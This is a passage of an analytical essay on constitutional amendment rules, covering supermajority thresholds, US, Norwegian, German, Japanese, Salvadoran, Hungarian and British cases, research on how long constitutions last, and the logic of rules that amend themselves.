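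The model doesn't give a specific threshold either. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, objects that the sum of Buchanan and Tullock's two curves has a single lowest point because of the shapes they gave the curves, and that other shapes produce several. For example, if both curves bend the other way, their sum is lowest at one of the two ends, so the best rule is either unanimity or letting any one person decide.

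### Why 64 per cent?

One theoretical argument that yields a specific threshold starts from the problem of cycles. Suppose three voters rank three constitutions, and the first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever constitution is in force, a majority prefers another. Raising the threshold doesn't rule this out, because with 100 voters and 100 options arranged in the same way, 99 voters can prefer a change every time.

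Caplin and Nalebuff proved in *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988) that a 64 per cent threshold eliminates all such cycles if voters are similar enough. Their theorem needs two conditions. First, in the simplest version, every voter has an ideal policy, which one can picture as a point on a map, and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Second, the density of ideal points across the electorate must be concave, which roughly means that voters are evenly spread or gather around a middle, without splitting into separate camps.

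To see why these conditions help, suppose the existing policy is the average of everyone's ideal points and somebody proposes an alternative. The voters closer to the alternative all lie beyond the line halfway between the two, so there can be no more of them than there are voters beyond a parallel line through the average. Under the second condition, a line through the average never has more than 1 − 1/*e* of the voters (about 63.2 per cent) on one side, however many dimensions the policy has. The alternative therefore falls short of 64 per cent. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) later proved in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that the average voter's favourite is unbeatable under much weaker conditions, which allow for bell-shaped distributions of opinion.

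A divided society can break the second condition. If a third of the voters sit at each corner of a triangle, then wherever the existing policy lies, some move brings it closer to two of the corners, and 67 per cent of voters will support that move. The 64 per cent rule therefore doesn't guarantee stability in a divided society, which may need stability most.

Even where the conditions hold, the theorem establishes only that a policy is stable, which doesn't make it a good one. A 64 per cent rule also protects many policies besides the average, including any old rule that 37 per cent of voters still like.

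### Article V and the thirteen smallest states

Amending the United States Constitution takes two stages under Article V. Congress proposes an amendment by a two-thirds vote in each house, or calls a convention to propose one if two-thirds of the state legislatures ask for it. Three-quarters of the states must then ratify, through their legislatures or through special conventions, whichever Congress chooses. With 50 states, 38 must ratify, so any 13 can block an amendment.

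The threshold is a number of states, regardless of their population. At the 2020 census, the 13 smallest states had 14.6 million inhabitants, or 4.4 per cent of the population of the 50 states. Their legislatures could in principle block an amendment that everyone else wanted, but they are an unlikely alliance, since they include both Vermont and Wyoming, which have voted for opposite parties for decades. A realistic blocking group is any 13 states with similar politics, which would normally contain many more people.

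The 38 least populous states had about 40 per cent of the population, so they could ratify an amendment opposed by the states where the other 60 per cent live. The House of Representatives makes this less likely because its seats are allocated by population and two-thirds of its members must already have agreed to the amendment.

An amendment has to clear every stage, so opponents need to block it at only one. A proposal to ban the burning of the American flag passed the House but failed by a single vote in the Senate. Tsebelis notes that every state had signalled it would ratify. The rule that three-quarters of the states must ratify was therefore no obstacle, and about a third of the senators were enough to stop the amendment.

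Article V sets no waiting period and no deadline. The states finished ratifying the Twenty-seventh Amendment in 1992, more than 200 years after Congress proposed it. Ratifications can therefore accumulate over generations, even if enough states never support the amendment at the same time.

### Norway puts an election in between

Norway requires less agreement than the United States but imposes a delay. Under Article 121 of its constitution, members must submit a proposal during the first three years of a four-year parliamentary term and publish it in print. The Storting can vote on it only after the next election, in the first three years of the new term, and two-thirds must agree. The wait is at least a year and can be almost seven. Norwegian parliaments serve fixed terms, so a government can't shorten the wait by calling an early election.

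The rule is meant to give voters the final say without a referendum. In its January 2026 *Innstilling fra kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen om tre grunnlovsforslag*, Parliament's constitutional committee argued that the arrangement works only if voters can learn what the proposals are before the election and roughly predict how their votes will affect them.

Both conditions are doubtful in practice. Any member can propose an amendment, and the Storting doesn't vote on it before the election, so voters may not know which parties support it. After the election, members must accept or reject the exact wording, even if they have found a mistake in it. Critics also point out that an ordinary Norwegian law needs two votes in parliament, while a constitutional amendment needs only one. In 1956, a committee called the lack of a first debate a great weakness.

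Three recent proposals would have added a decision before the election. One would have dropped any amendment supported by fewer than a third of members at that stage, and another set the threshold at a quarter. The third would have introduced a two-thirds recommendation but let every proposal go forward regardless. Most of the committee replied that the existing rules had worked well and that more procedure might not bring more public debate, since the Storting's recent debates and seminars on proposals had attracted little interest. The Storting rejected all three on 3 February 2026. The reformers understood the problem better, but the majority's doubt about their solution was also reasonable.

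The delay doesn't stop changes that have broad support. In May 2024 the Storting strengthened the courts' constitutional protection with 168 votes in favour and one member absent (ConstitutionNet, *Norway adopts constitutional amendments on judiciary*, 2024). On the day in 2026 that it rejected the three procedural proposals, it also voted 141 to 26 against replacing the monarchy with a republic (ConstitutionNet, *Norway's parliament rejects proposed constitutional amendment switching from monarchy to republic*, 2026).

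Article 115 of Norway's constitution also lets the Storting transfer limited powers to an international organisation without waiting for an election, but this requires a higher share of the votes, three-quarters. In a later Storting committee report, members who want to revise the article complain that parliament has used it only twice since 1962, even though it has given up far-reaching powers in that time.

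### Germany, March 2025

A German vote in 2025 shows how much can depend on which parliament is sitting. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, limits government borrowing through a "debt brake". After the February 2025 election, Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats wanted to exempt much defence spending from the limit and borrow heavily for infrastructure. Amending the Basic Law requires a two-thirds majority in both the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states.

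In the new Bundestag of 630 members, an amendment would need 420 votes, so 211 members could block it. The far-right Alternative for Germany and the Left Party would together have 216, as Eunews (2025) reported. Even if everyone else voted in favour, the amendment would be six votes short. The two parties had no common programme, but a blocking minority only needs to vote the same way. Alternative for Germany wanted to keep the debt brake as it was, while the Left objected to the military spending.

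The old Bundestag of 733 members remained in office until the new members took their seats on 25 March. In the old Bundestag, the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens had 31 votes more than the 489 they needed, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German parliament adopts reform*. Merz and his allies therefore brought the amendment to the old parliament. It passed on 18 March by 512 votes to 206, and the Bundesrat approved it three days later with 53 of its 69 votes, according to OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw.

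The threshold still mattered in the old parliament, because the amendment couldn't pass without the Greens. They had rejected the first version, and they used their position to win substantial changes, which the law firm Noerr described in *Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending* (2025). The threshold made the two larger parties bargain with a third, as a supermajority rule is supposed to do.

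DW (2025) reported that the Left's Heidi Reichinnek complained that the other parties had chosen the old parliament because they feared losing in the new one. The amendment met every formal requirement, but the arithmetic supports her, because voters had already elected a parliament that could have refused it. Members of four parties also asked the Federal Constitutional Court to stop the special session, but the vote went ahead, according to Oppenhoff's *Bundestag adopts historic fiscal package* (2025).

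Norway's rule would have made this manoeuvre impossible. A proposal from March 2025 would have had to wait until after the following German election, due in 2029. That would have delayed the defence spending by four years, which Merz and his allies would have regarded as a serious danger. The two-thirds rule now protects the amendment itself, because 211 members of the Bundestag can block a later majority from restoring the old borrowing limit.

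## What hard and easy amendment rules have done in practice

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton traced the world's national constitutions since 1789 and found that the easily amended ones lasted longest. Jefferson wanted constitutions to expire after 19 years, and about half have lasted no longer than that, though they ended because of wars, coups and ambitious presidents rather than expiry dates.

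### How long constitutions last

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. It counts a change as an amendment if the people making it followed the existing amendment procedure, and as a replacement if they did not. A constitution's life ended when another replaced it or a government formally suspended it. Of the 792 constitutions in the data, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended, and 192 were still in force.

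Nobody knows how long the constitutions now in force will last, which makes average lifespans hard to calculate. Leaving them out would make constitutions look more fragile than they are, because the durable ones are the most likely to still be in force. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who outlive a study, treats each constitution still in force as having lasted at least as long as its present age. By this method, half of all constitutions end by age 18 and only 19 per cent reach 50. Lifespans average 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa.

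Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's book *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) raised the median to 19 years. Their 2006 draft of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gave a median of only eight years and a mean of 14.9 for 736 constitutions. The draft's figures seem to be plain averages of recorded ages, which would explain why its median is so much lower. In *Made to Be Broken*, an interview with Leviton, Richard Albert called 19 years the global average and put the average for democracies at 43.

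The hazard is the chance that a constitution of a given age will die within the year. In the 2007 paper, it peaks around ages 10 and 35 and stays fairly high until almost 50. According to Elkins's blog post *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, the hazard in the 2009 book peaks only once, at age 15, at about 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions, and falls to about 20 per 1,000 at age 50. Those rates look too low, because the yearly risk has to average about 36 per 1,000 for half of all constitutions to die within 19 years. The exact shape of the curve therefore deserves little weight.

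A falling hazard also doesn't prove that constitutions grow stronger with age, because those in unstable countries tend to fail first. The ones that last 50 years come mostly from stable countries, where the risk was low from the start.

### Why flexible constitutions survive

Elkins and colleagues consider a ruler who wants something the constitution forbids, such as another term. The ruler can give up, change the constitution by amendment or reinterpretation, or discard it. Easy amendment makes changing the constitution more attractive than discarding it. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and issued another. Later presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia who wanted to run again had their term limits amended instead. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela faced hostile legislatures and could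 not use the normal amendment process, so they replaced their constitutions, in 1993 and 1999.

To test the theory, Elkins and colleagues first estimated how each feature of an amendment procedure, such as the number of bodies involved, affects the chance of an amendment in a given year. They used these estimates to score how easy each constitution is to amend. They then fitted a Weibull model, in which a constitution's risk of death rises or falls steadily with age and each factor multiplies that risk. A figure of 0.5 in the table means half the yearly risk, other things being equal.

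| Factor | Effect on yearly risk of death |
|---|---|
| Coup in the same year or the two before | × 2.2 |
| Defeat in war | × 1.5 |
| Courts may review laws against the constitution | × 0.57 |
| Longest text rather than shortest | × 0.26 |
| Easiest amendment procedure rather than hardest | × 0.05 |

Few constitutions are at either extreme, so a comparison nearer the middle is more informative. A constitution that is one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70 per cent chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13 per cent for one that is one standard deviation harder.

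The evidence on inclusion is weaker. Constitutions ratified by referendum or by an elected convention lasted longer in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a referendum may mean little. Constitutions written during a move towards democracy were only slightly more durable. Longer texts survived somewhat longer, although Elkins and colleagues had expected detailed constitutions to fail more easily because specific commitments are more likely to get in a ruler's way.

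These figures measure how long a constitution survives, not how well it works. A constitution that lets a president abolish his term limit lasts longer than one he must overthrow to stay in office, but both countries lose the limit. Mexico's constitution of 1917 has survived with its one-term limit intact, which Elkins and colleagues attribute to the great respect it commands.

The study also cannot show that an easy amendment rule makes a constitution last longer, because countries did not adopt their rules at random. Where political factions trust one another, founders can accept an easy rule, but the constitution might have lasted under a hard one too. The American constitution is among the hardest to amend and is also the oldest in the data. Elkins and colleagues caution against causal conclusions when they compare constitutional longevity with democratic stability and foreign investment,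 and the same caution applies to amendment rules.

### Why rankings of difficulty disagree

Studies of this kind depend on measuring how hard a constitution is to amend, and scholars do this in very different ways. Donald Lutz's pioneering 1994 index concentrated on the majorities required. Other researchers counted the bodies that must agree or gave points for hurdles such as a referendum. Tsebelis (2025), in *Changing the Rules*, builds an index from veto players, the people or institutions whose consent a change needs, and the majority required in each. The chapter *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate* compares this index with seven others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the correlations range from 0.78, for the 17 countries it shares with Rasch and Congleton's index, down to 0.09, for the 66 it shares with Ginsburg and Melton's.

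Much of the disagreement over which constitutions are hard to amend arises because founders use high majorities and additional bodies as substitutes for each other. Among countries where one body can amend the constitution, 89 per cent require at least two-thirds of the vote, compared with 52 per cent where three bodies must agree. Bulgaria requires three-quarters of a single chamber, while Denmark requires simple majorities in three separate bodies, so Bulgaria ranks as harder on an index of majorities and Denmark on an index of bodies. Garoupa and Botelho score 37 countries on eight procedural features and rank Denmark's constitution as the easiest to amend, although it was last changed in 1953.

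Albert thinks such rankings are bound to fail because they leave out unwritten amendment rules, public reverence for the text, and changes in difficulty over time. Tsebelis replies with a simulation in *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*. He gives imaginary countries a written rule plus a larger random element that represents unwritten norms, and sets the true effect of the written rule at −0.6. The estimated effect is −1.4 with five countries but −0.62 with 100, so the unwritten norms roughly cancel out. This answers Albert's objection for averages, but even with 100 countries, the written rule explains only about 6 per cent of the variation in how often they amend. It would therefore be of little help to a founder, who needs to predict what will happen in one particular country.

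### Amendment culture

In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton analysed 790 constitutions and found that features of the amendment procedure did not reliably predict how often countries amend. Higher vote thresholds were even associated with more amendments. Amendment culture was a better predictor. They define it as a society's shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable, regardless of the issue or the pressure for change. They had no surveys of these attitudes, so they used the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution as a proxy.

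The past amendment rate is a weak substitute for culture because, as Tsebelis found, most democracies in his sample kept equally demanding amendment rules when they replaced their constitutions. A country that amended often under both its old and new constitutions may have kept the same culture, the same rule or both. Tsebelis also shows that adding the past rate to a statistical model can hide real effects of the rules. In a simulation where three procedural features had true effects of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, the model's estimates with 100 observations were −0.58, 0.10 and −0.01. These results undermine the claim that rules don't matter, but they don't show how much culture matters.

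His own study covers 103 democracies and the share of years in which each amended its constitution. He found that rigid constitutions consistently have few amendments, while the number varies widely among flexible ones. On his fitted line, a country where a simple majority of one chamber is enough amends in about 37 per cent of years, and a country with a rigidity score close to that of the United States amends in about 7 per cent. Spain, for example, has a flexible constitution whose ordinary amendment procedure requires only three-fifths of each house, but Spaniards amended it just twice in its first 35 years.

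Tsebelis's finding is the most convincing of these results because a hard rule can stop people from making a change they want, but people may not want change even when the rule is easy. The finding doesn't show how many needed reforms the hard rules blocked. Politicians rarely propose amendments that they expect to lose, so those reforms don't appear in the data. A country may also rarely amend its constitution because its people are content or because its judges keep it up to date through their rulings.

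### Japan, Germany and Norway

Japan and West Germany both wrote new constitutions under Allied occupation, and both require two-thirds majorities in parliament to amend them. Japan's took effect in 1947 and had not been amended by early December 2026. German legislators amended theirs, the Basic Law, in 34 different years between 1951 and 2012, and several times since.

The rules explain part of the difference. Unlike Germany, Japan requires a referendum to amend its constitution, and its parliament has never put an amendment to the voters. Tsuneo Kitamura, a lawmaker in the governing Liberal Democratic Party, called this "extremely abnormal" in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026). His party wants Article 9 to mention the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military. Japan Today reported that Prime Minister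 Sanae Takaichi wanted a proposal "in sight" by early 2027. Opposition lawmakers replied that revision was not a priority for voters, and about 14,000 people rallied outside parliament to defend the existing text.

The two constitutions also differ in how much they cover. Lutz argued that the more functions of government a constitution deals with, the more often people amend it. The Basic Law specifies in detail which powers belong to the federation and which to the states, so an ordinary administrative reform may need an amendment. Japan's constitution leaves electoral districts and voting methods to ordinary law, which parliament can change by simple majority. Japan has therefore changed many rules by statute that another country would have to change by constitutional amendment. Article 9 is different because it renounces war outright, and pressure to change it led the cabinet to reinterpret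 it in 2014.

Counting amendments also exaggerates how much Germany's constitution has changed. Tsebelis asked country experts to rate amendments as insignificant, significant or exceptional, and only seven of the 34 years in which Germany amended its constitution scored above insignificant. Such ratings are rough. For example, the experts rated 2009, the year Germany adopted its debt brake, as insignificant.

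Norway's constitution of 1814 is one of the oldest in force, and its survival fits the theory that flexibility prolongs a constitution's life. Although an election must take place between an amendment's proposal and the vote on it, Norwegians amended the constitution in 54 different years between 1898 and 2012. The experts rated the amendments as more than insignificant in only three of those years, including 1905, when Norway left its union with Sweden. But one of the largest changes in Norwegian government happened without an amendment. From 1884, after parliament had impeached the king's ministers, governments needed parliament's support to stay in office. Norwegians did not write this principle into the constitution until 2007.

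### Where the pressure goes when amendment is blocked

Lutz inferred that if a constitution lasts a long time with few amendments, people must be revising it by some other means. Elkins and colleagues likewise treat amendment and judicial reinterpretation as partial substitutes. Tsebelis argues that politicians resort to amendment when neither legislation nor interpretation will get them what they want.

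American child labour law shows how judicial reinterpretation can achieve what a failed amendment was meant to. The Supreme Court struck down federal laws against child labour in 1918 and 1922. Congress proposed an amendment in 1924, but only 28 of the 48 states ratified it, and it needed 36. In 1938 Congress passed another law. By the time the Court ruled on it in 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt had appointed five of the justices, and the Court upheld the law and overruled its 1918 decision. The correction took 23 years and depended on when judges retired. It is also less secure than an amendment, because a later Court can overrule the 1941 decision in the same way.

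Formal and informal constitutional change are hard to separate, even in the United States. *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V* argues that legally questionable amendments have been the norm in American history, and that their success has not depended mainly on following the written rules. After the Civil War, for example, Congress made southern states ratify the Fourteenth Amendment before it would readmit their representatives.

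Canada's constitution still allows the federal government to annul a provincial law within a year of its passage. The federal government last did so in 1943, and most Canadian lawyers now regard the power as dead from disuse. Politicians avoided a difficult negotiation by leaving the text unchanged, but a future government could try to revive the power.

Officials may also disobey a rule openly. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's imprisonment in court, at the start of the Civil War, although the constitution's suspension clause appears in the article on Congress. Congress authorised suspension two years later. Disobedience is the fastest form of informal change and the easiest to abuse, because the person who breaks the rule also decides whether the emergency justifies breaking it.

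### How the Americans got round unanimity in 1787

The most drastic response to a blocked amendment is to replace the whole constitution. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, took effect in 1781 and could be changed only if Congress and the legislatures of all thirteen states agreed. Congress could not levy taxes, and the states often failed to pay the contributions it requested. In 1781 it asked for the power to charge a 5 per cent duty on imports, but Rhode Island refused. It tried again in 1783, but New York would agree only on conditions that Congress rejected. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that the Articles were never amended.

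In February 1787 Congress called a convention in Philadelphia for the "sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution and a new procedure for adopting it. Approval by nine states would be enough, and specially elected conventions would decide rather than the state legislatures, which stood to lose power. Congress passed the document on to the states without endorsing it. Elkins and colleagues classify the change as a replacement because the founders ignored both their instructions and the amendment procedure.

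Under the nine-state rule, the new constitution would apply only among the states that ratified it, so the others could not force Rhode Island to join, but Rhode Island could no longer keep them in the old confederation. Rhode Island had sent no delegates to Philadelphia, and its voters rejected the constitution by a huge margin in 1788. By the spring of 1790 the other twelve states had joined, and the United States Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with Rhode Island. In May a Rhode Island convention ratified the constitution by 34 votes to 32.

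The unanimity rule let any state veto an amendment but gave it no means to stop the others from leaving. A minority's power to block change depends on how few alternatives the majority has. In 1787 the majority had a good one, since eleven or twelve states could form a workable country without the rest. Citizens of a unified country with one army and one treasury usually can't leave their opponents behind, so replacing their constitution tends to mean a struggle for control of the government.

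The delegates also chose to add safeguards to their bypass by publishing the text and submitting it to elected conventions that could reject it. Vargas did neither when he bypassed his constitution in 1937. People who go outside the amendment procedure might not adopt such safeguards, which is a strong reason to keep the procedure usable.

### How much past correction was informal

Elkins and colleagues found 1,677 amendments to written constitutions, compared with 600 constitutions that were replaced or suspended. But most amendments change little. Across 92 features of constitutional texts, the versions before and after a year of amendments correlate at 0.98, while a replacement correlates with its predecessor at only 0.53. A large share of the major changes to written constitutions, perhaps most, therefore happened outside the amendment procedure. These figures exclude informal changes,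 such as reinterpretations and abandoned powers, which leave no mark in the text and have never been counted.

Many of those changes were not corrections. About half of all constitutional replacements took effect within three years of a shift towards democracy or dictatorship, and a new constitution can serve either. Reinterpretation has an equally mixed record. American judges eventually allowed child labour laws, but earlier judges had invented the obstacle to them.

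How much correction happened informally probably depended heavily on the amendment rule. In Germany, legislators have made many adjustments, small and large, by formal amendment. In the United States and Japan, where amendment is harder, judges, cabinets and officials made much of the adjustment by reinterpreting the existing text. The American constitution has lasted under one of the world's hardest amendment rules partly because these people could reinterpret it. Founders who copied the rule but had no one to reinterpret the text, as might happen if machines enforced it, could end up with something closer to the Articles of Confederation.

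## Changing the amendment rule itself

The delegates at Philadelphia ignored their amendment rule when they replaced it, but politicians more often use the existing rule to change itself. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, found that this had happened in 47 of the 50 American states and in every country he investigated that had a written constitution. Lawyers treat it as routine, but logicians have had trouble explaining why the result is valid. Politicians who control the procedure can also use it to decide how easily their successors may undo their work.

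### Can a rule authorise its own replacement?

The Danish jurist Alf Ross described the difficulty in *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969). Suppose a constitution allows amendments if, and only if, three-fifths of parliament agrees. Three-fifths of parliament then votes to replace this rule with one that requires two-thirds. A lawyer would justify the new rule by saying that three-fifths agreed to it. But under the new rule, three-fifths isn't enough to make an amendment valid. The new rule contradicts the premise it depends on, and in ordinary logic a consistent set of premises can't yield a conclusion that contradicts one of them.

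The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that the two rules are never in force at the same time, so nobody has to obey both. Ross thought this removed the practical conflict but left the logical one, because withdrawing a premise halfway through a proof doesn't make the proof valid. John Finnis, another legal philosopher, distinguished laws that lapse with the authority behind them from laws that outlast it. Staff, for example, keep their jobs when the manager who hired them resigns. If amendment rules also outlast their authority, the new rule can survive the repeal of the old one, although Ross would say that logic has no equivalent.

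Ross's solution was an unwritten rule above the constitution. As quoted in Suber's *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, it requires people to obey the present amending authority "until this authority itself points out a successor", then obey the successor, and so on. The higher rule authorises any change to the written amendment rule, so the written rule never amends itself. But nobody can ever change the higher rule. Suber also objects that Ross invented it to avoid the paradox, and that it doesn't describe what legislators do.

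Where a constitution has two amendment procedures, reformers can avoid the puzzle of self-amendment by using each procedure to amend the other. But most amendment rules have not changed this way, and Suber's main answer is to stop treating legal validity as a kind of proof. He argues that a rule is law if a society's people and officials accept it as law, and they have repeatedly accepted self-amendment without noticing or minding the contradiction. The comparison with proof also fails because no legal system could have begun if every valid law needed an earlier and higher law to authorise it.

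Suber's answer is the most convincing account of what happens in practice. It implies that any legal rule can eventually be changed, because later generations can always accept a repeal that the founders prohibited. This only helps people who want to correct a bad rule a little, since widespread acceptance isn't a procedure anyone can start. Suber grants that acceptance can also rest on ignorance or fear of violence. His answer also relies on officials who can overlook a contradiction, which software might not do when an update changes how it accepts later updates.

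### Rules that survive their own procedure

A rule that people may change can still last if too few of them want to change it. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) calls a voting rule self-stable if it would survive a vote under its own procedure. If a group needs *s* votes to make any change, including a change to *s*, the rule is self-stable when no alternative rule has *s* or more members who prefer it to the current one.

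In Barbera and Jackson's model, people choose a voting rule before they know which proposals will come up, but each knows how likely they are to favour change. One example has ten voters, made up of six reformers, who each have a 99 per cent chance of supporting any proposed change, and four conservatives, who each have a 1 per cent chance. Everyone wants the group's decisions to match their own views as often as possible. Barbera and Jackson calculate that the reformers' preferred threshold for a change is four votes and the conservatives' is eight.

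| Votes needed | Who can change the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | All ten prefer 4 | Unstable |
| 4 | Four conservatives can raise it | Unstable |
| 5 or 6 | Six reformers can lower it to 4 | Unstable |
| 7 or 8 | Neither group has enough votes | Self-stable |
| 9 or 10 | All ten prefer 8 | Unstable |

A simple majority of six is unstable. A single defection among the reformers would usually defeat a reform, so they vote to lower the threshold to four. The conservatives now have enough votes to raise it to eight, and the six reformers can't lower it again. Reformers who anticipated this would have left the threshold at six, but the definition of self-stability considers only one change at a time.

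The example also shows that a stable rule can be a poor one. When a change needs seven or eight votes, the six people who want it will nearly always lose. Barbera and Jackson say they are explaining which rules last and make no claim about which are best. Some groups have no self-stable rule. In another example, with a group of five, two voters can raise the threshold from two to three, and the other three can then lower it again.

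Many constitutions require more votes to change the voting rule than to pass an ordinary law. In California, by contrast, school bonds needed the support of two-thirds of voters until 2000, but a simple majority could change that requirement. That year, 53.4 per cent voted to lower the threshold to 55 per cent.

In Barbera and Jackson's model, simple majority rule is always stable if changing it takes unanimity. It is less secure if changing it takes two-thirds. In a group of sixteen, for example, eleven strong reformers have just over two-thirds of the votes and would use them to lower the threshold for ordinary decisions below half. Barbera and Jackson assume that the rule for changing the rules stays fixed, though real politicians need not leave it alone.

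### El Salvador makes amendment easier

El Salvador's constitution used to require two successive legislatures to agree to an amendment. Under the old text of Article 248, the first legislature approved it by simple majority and the next ratified it by two-thirds (El Salvador in English, *El Salvador Congress amended constitution Article 248 for enhanced legislative efficiency*, 2024). Article 248 also barred any amendment to the limits on presidential re-election.

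President Nayib Bukele's allies weakened those limits before they changed the amendment procedure. In May 2021 a new legislature controlled by his party removed and replaced the judges of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber. Four months later, the new judges reinterpreted the constitution to let a president run for a second consecutive term. *Presidential reelection and unconstitutional mutations in El Salvador* (2025) treats this ruling as an unlawful change to the constitution. Bukele won a second term in February 2024.

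On 29 April 2024, El Salvador's outgoing legislature approved a second route to amendment, in which a single legislature could both pass and ratify a change with a three-quarters vote of its members. Salvadorans had already elected the next legislature in February, so they had no chance to vote on the proposal. In El Salvador Now's *Article on constitution reform is unamendable clause according to specialists* (2024), the constitutional lawyer Enrique Anaya objected that the courts had always required the first vote to come before the election. He also argued that Article 248 was implicitly unamendable because it contains the rules for amending the rest of the constitution. The new legislature ratified the change anyway on 29 January 2025. Bukele's party and its allies held 57 of the 60 seats, according to AP's *El Salvador’s Congress clears hurdle to speed constitutional reforms* (2025).

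The new procedure raised the ratification threshold from two-thirds of votes to three-quarters, or from 40 members to 45. A ruling bloc with 57 members could meet either threshold. The procedure also removed the requirement to wait for an election, which had been the more important safeguard.

The legislature used the faster route six months later. On 31 July 2025 it abolished presidential term limits, lengthened the term from five years to six and ended run-off elections. International IDEA's *El Salvador* (2025) records that all 57 members of the ruling bloc voted in favour, and that the changes shortened Bukele's current term so that he could stand again in 2027. The process took three hours and 47 minutes, according to El Salvador Now's *From Term Limits to No Limits* (2025). The revised Article 248 still prohibited changes to the re-election rules, but the judges appointed in 2021 did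 not stop the legislature.

Bukele registered as a candidate for a third term on 20 November 2026 (Dominican Republic Post, *El Salvador’s Bukele seeks third term after constitution change*, 2026). He is likely to win because his crackdown on gangs is very popular. His allies might therefore have abolished term limits even under the old procedure, but they would have had to wait for the legislature due in 2027 to ratify the change. The earlier replacement of the judges probably mattered more, because it removed the people who could have enforced the prohibition.

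### Hungary makes policy harder to change

Hungary's Fidesz party used its supermajority to make ordinary policy harder to change. After communist rule ended, Hungarian legislators required a two-thirds vote to change laws on a few sensitive subjects, such as courts, elections and citizenship, so that rival parties would have to compromise. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz and its allies won two-thirds of parliament in 2010 and could then change these laws without other parties' consent. According to Beáta Bakó's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Fidesz renamed these statutes cardinal laws and added ordinary policy to them, including pensions, some tax rules, and migration and asylum. The number of cardinal laws rose above thirty.

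According to Bakó, Fidesz expected that a later government with only a simple majority could not change these policies. But Fidesz never raised the two-thirds threshold for amending the constitution. It could meet that threshold alone, and it adopted 15 amendments in 14 years.

Fidesz also changed the electoral system to favour the largest party. It abolished the second round in single-member districts, so a candidate could win without a majority, and gave the winners' parties extra votes in the allocation of list seats. In 2014, Fidesz won 133 of 199 seats with about 45 per cent of the vote, exactly the number needed for a two-thirds majority. A threshold set as a share of seats protects a constitution much less when one party can rewrite the rules that turn votes into seats.

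In April 2026 this system helped the opposition. Péter Magyar's new Tisza party won 141 seats, Fidesz and its ally 52, and the far-right Our Homeland six (D&T, *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority*, 2026). Priebus (2026) notes that Tisza won its supermajority despite media bias and an electoral system designed to favour incumbents. The other parties have 58 members, nine too few to block a change. Tisza can therefore lawfully amend both the constitution and the cardinal laws (OSW, 2026).

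The cardinal laws thus failed to bind the first government that opposed them, but only because it won by a landslide, which no one seeking to reform those laws could control. If Tisza had 132 seats instead of 141, it could still have passed a budget and ordinary laws, but its 67 opponents could have preserved Fidesz's rules on pensions and asylum.

On 13 May, a month after the election, Bakó was still urging the new government to abolish most cardinal laws and let simple majorities decide their subjects again. Tisza has an obvious incentive to keep them and fill them with its own policies while it has the votes. Verfassungsblog's *Two-Thirds Majority Is Essential but Not Enough* (2026) warned the day after the election that rebuilding by constitutional majority could reproduce the old regime's habit of making laws without its opponents.

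### May a legislature bind its successors?

Fidesz at least had two-thirds of parliament when it required two-thirds for later changes. A harder case is a bare majority that tries to impose the same requirement. Under the traditional British doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty, Parliament can make or repeal any law, so no Parliament can bind a later one. In 2011, Parliament required a two-thirds vote of the House of Commons to call most early elections. On 28 October 2019, Prime Minister Boris Johnson won only 299 of the 434 votes he needed. He then introduced a one-page bill to set an election date despite the 2011 law. It needed only a simple majority, and the Commons passed it the next day.

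Hart pointed out that calling a parliament all-powerful can mean two things. A parliament with continuing power can do anything except permanently limit its own power. A parliament with self-embracing power can also do that, but is then no longer all-powerful. Suber recounts a long British argument over whether the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected chamber, could validly consent to its own abolition. The Lords could do so if Parliament's power is self-embracing, but perhaps not if it is continuing.

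The British courts considered a similar question in *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005). The Parliament Act 1911 let the Commons pass most bills without the Lords' consent after a delay of two years. In 1949 the Commons used this procedure to shorten the delay to one year. When it later used the shorter procedure to ban hunting with dogs, supporters of hunting argued that the 1949 Act was invalid, because a body given a limited power may not use it to enlarge that power. All nine judges who heard the case rejected this argument. The 1911 Act covered any public bill apart from a few stated exceptions, and a bill to amend the Act itself was not one of them.

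One exception is a bill to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years, which still needs the Lords' consent. The judges discussed whether the Commons could get round this in two steps, first removing the exception without the Lords and then postponing the election. Lord Bingham thought it could. Lord Nicholls and several others thought the exception implicitly ruled out the first step too, since otherwise it would be worthless. The judges did not have to decide the point, but Lord Nicholls's reading is better for keeping a government removable. Bukele's allies did something similar when they changed the amendment procedure first and then the term limits. Lawyers call this manoeuvre double amendment, and *A Fossilised Constitution?* (2004) discusses its general form alongside Ross's puzzle.

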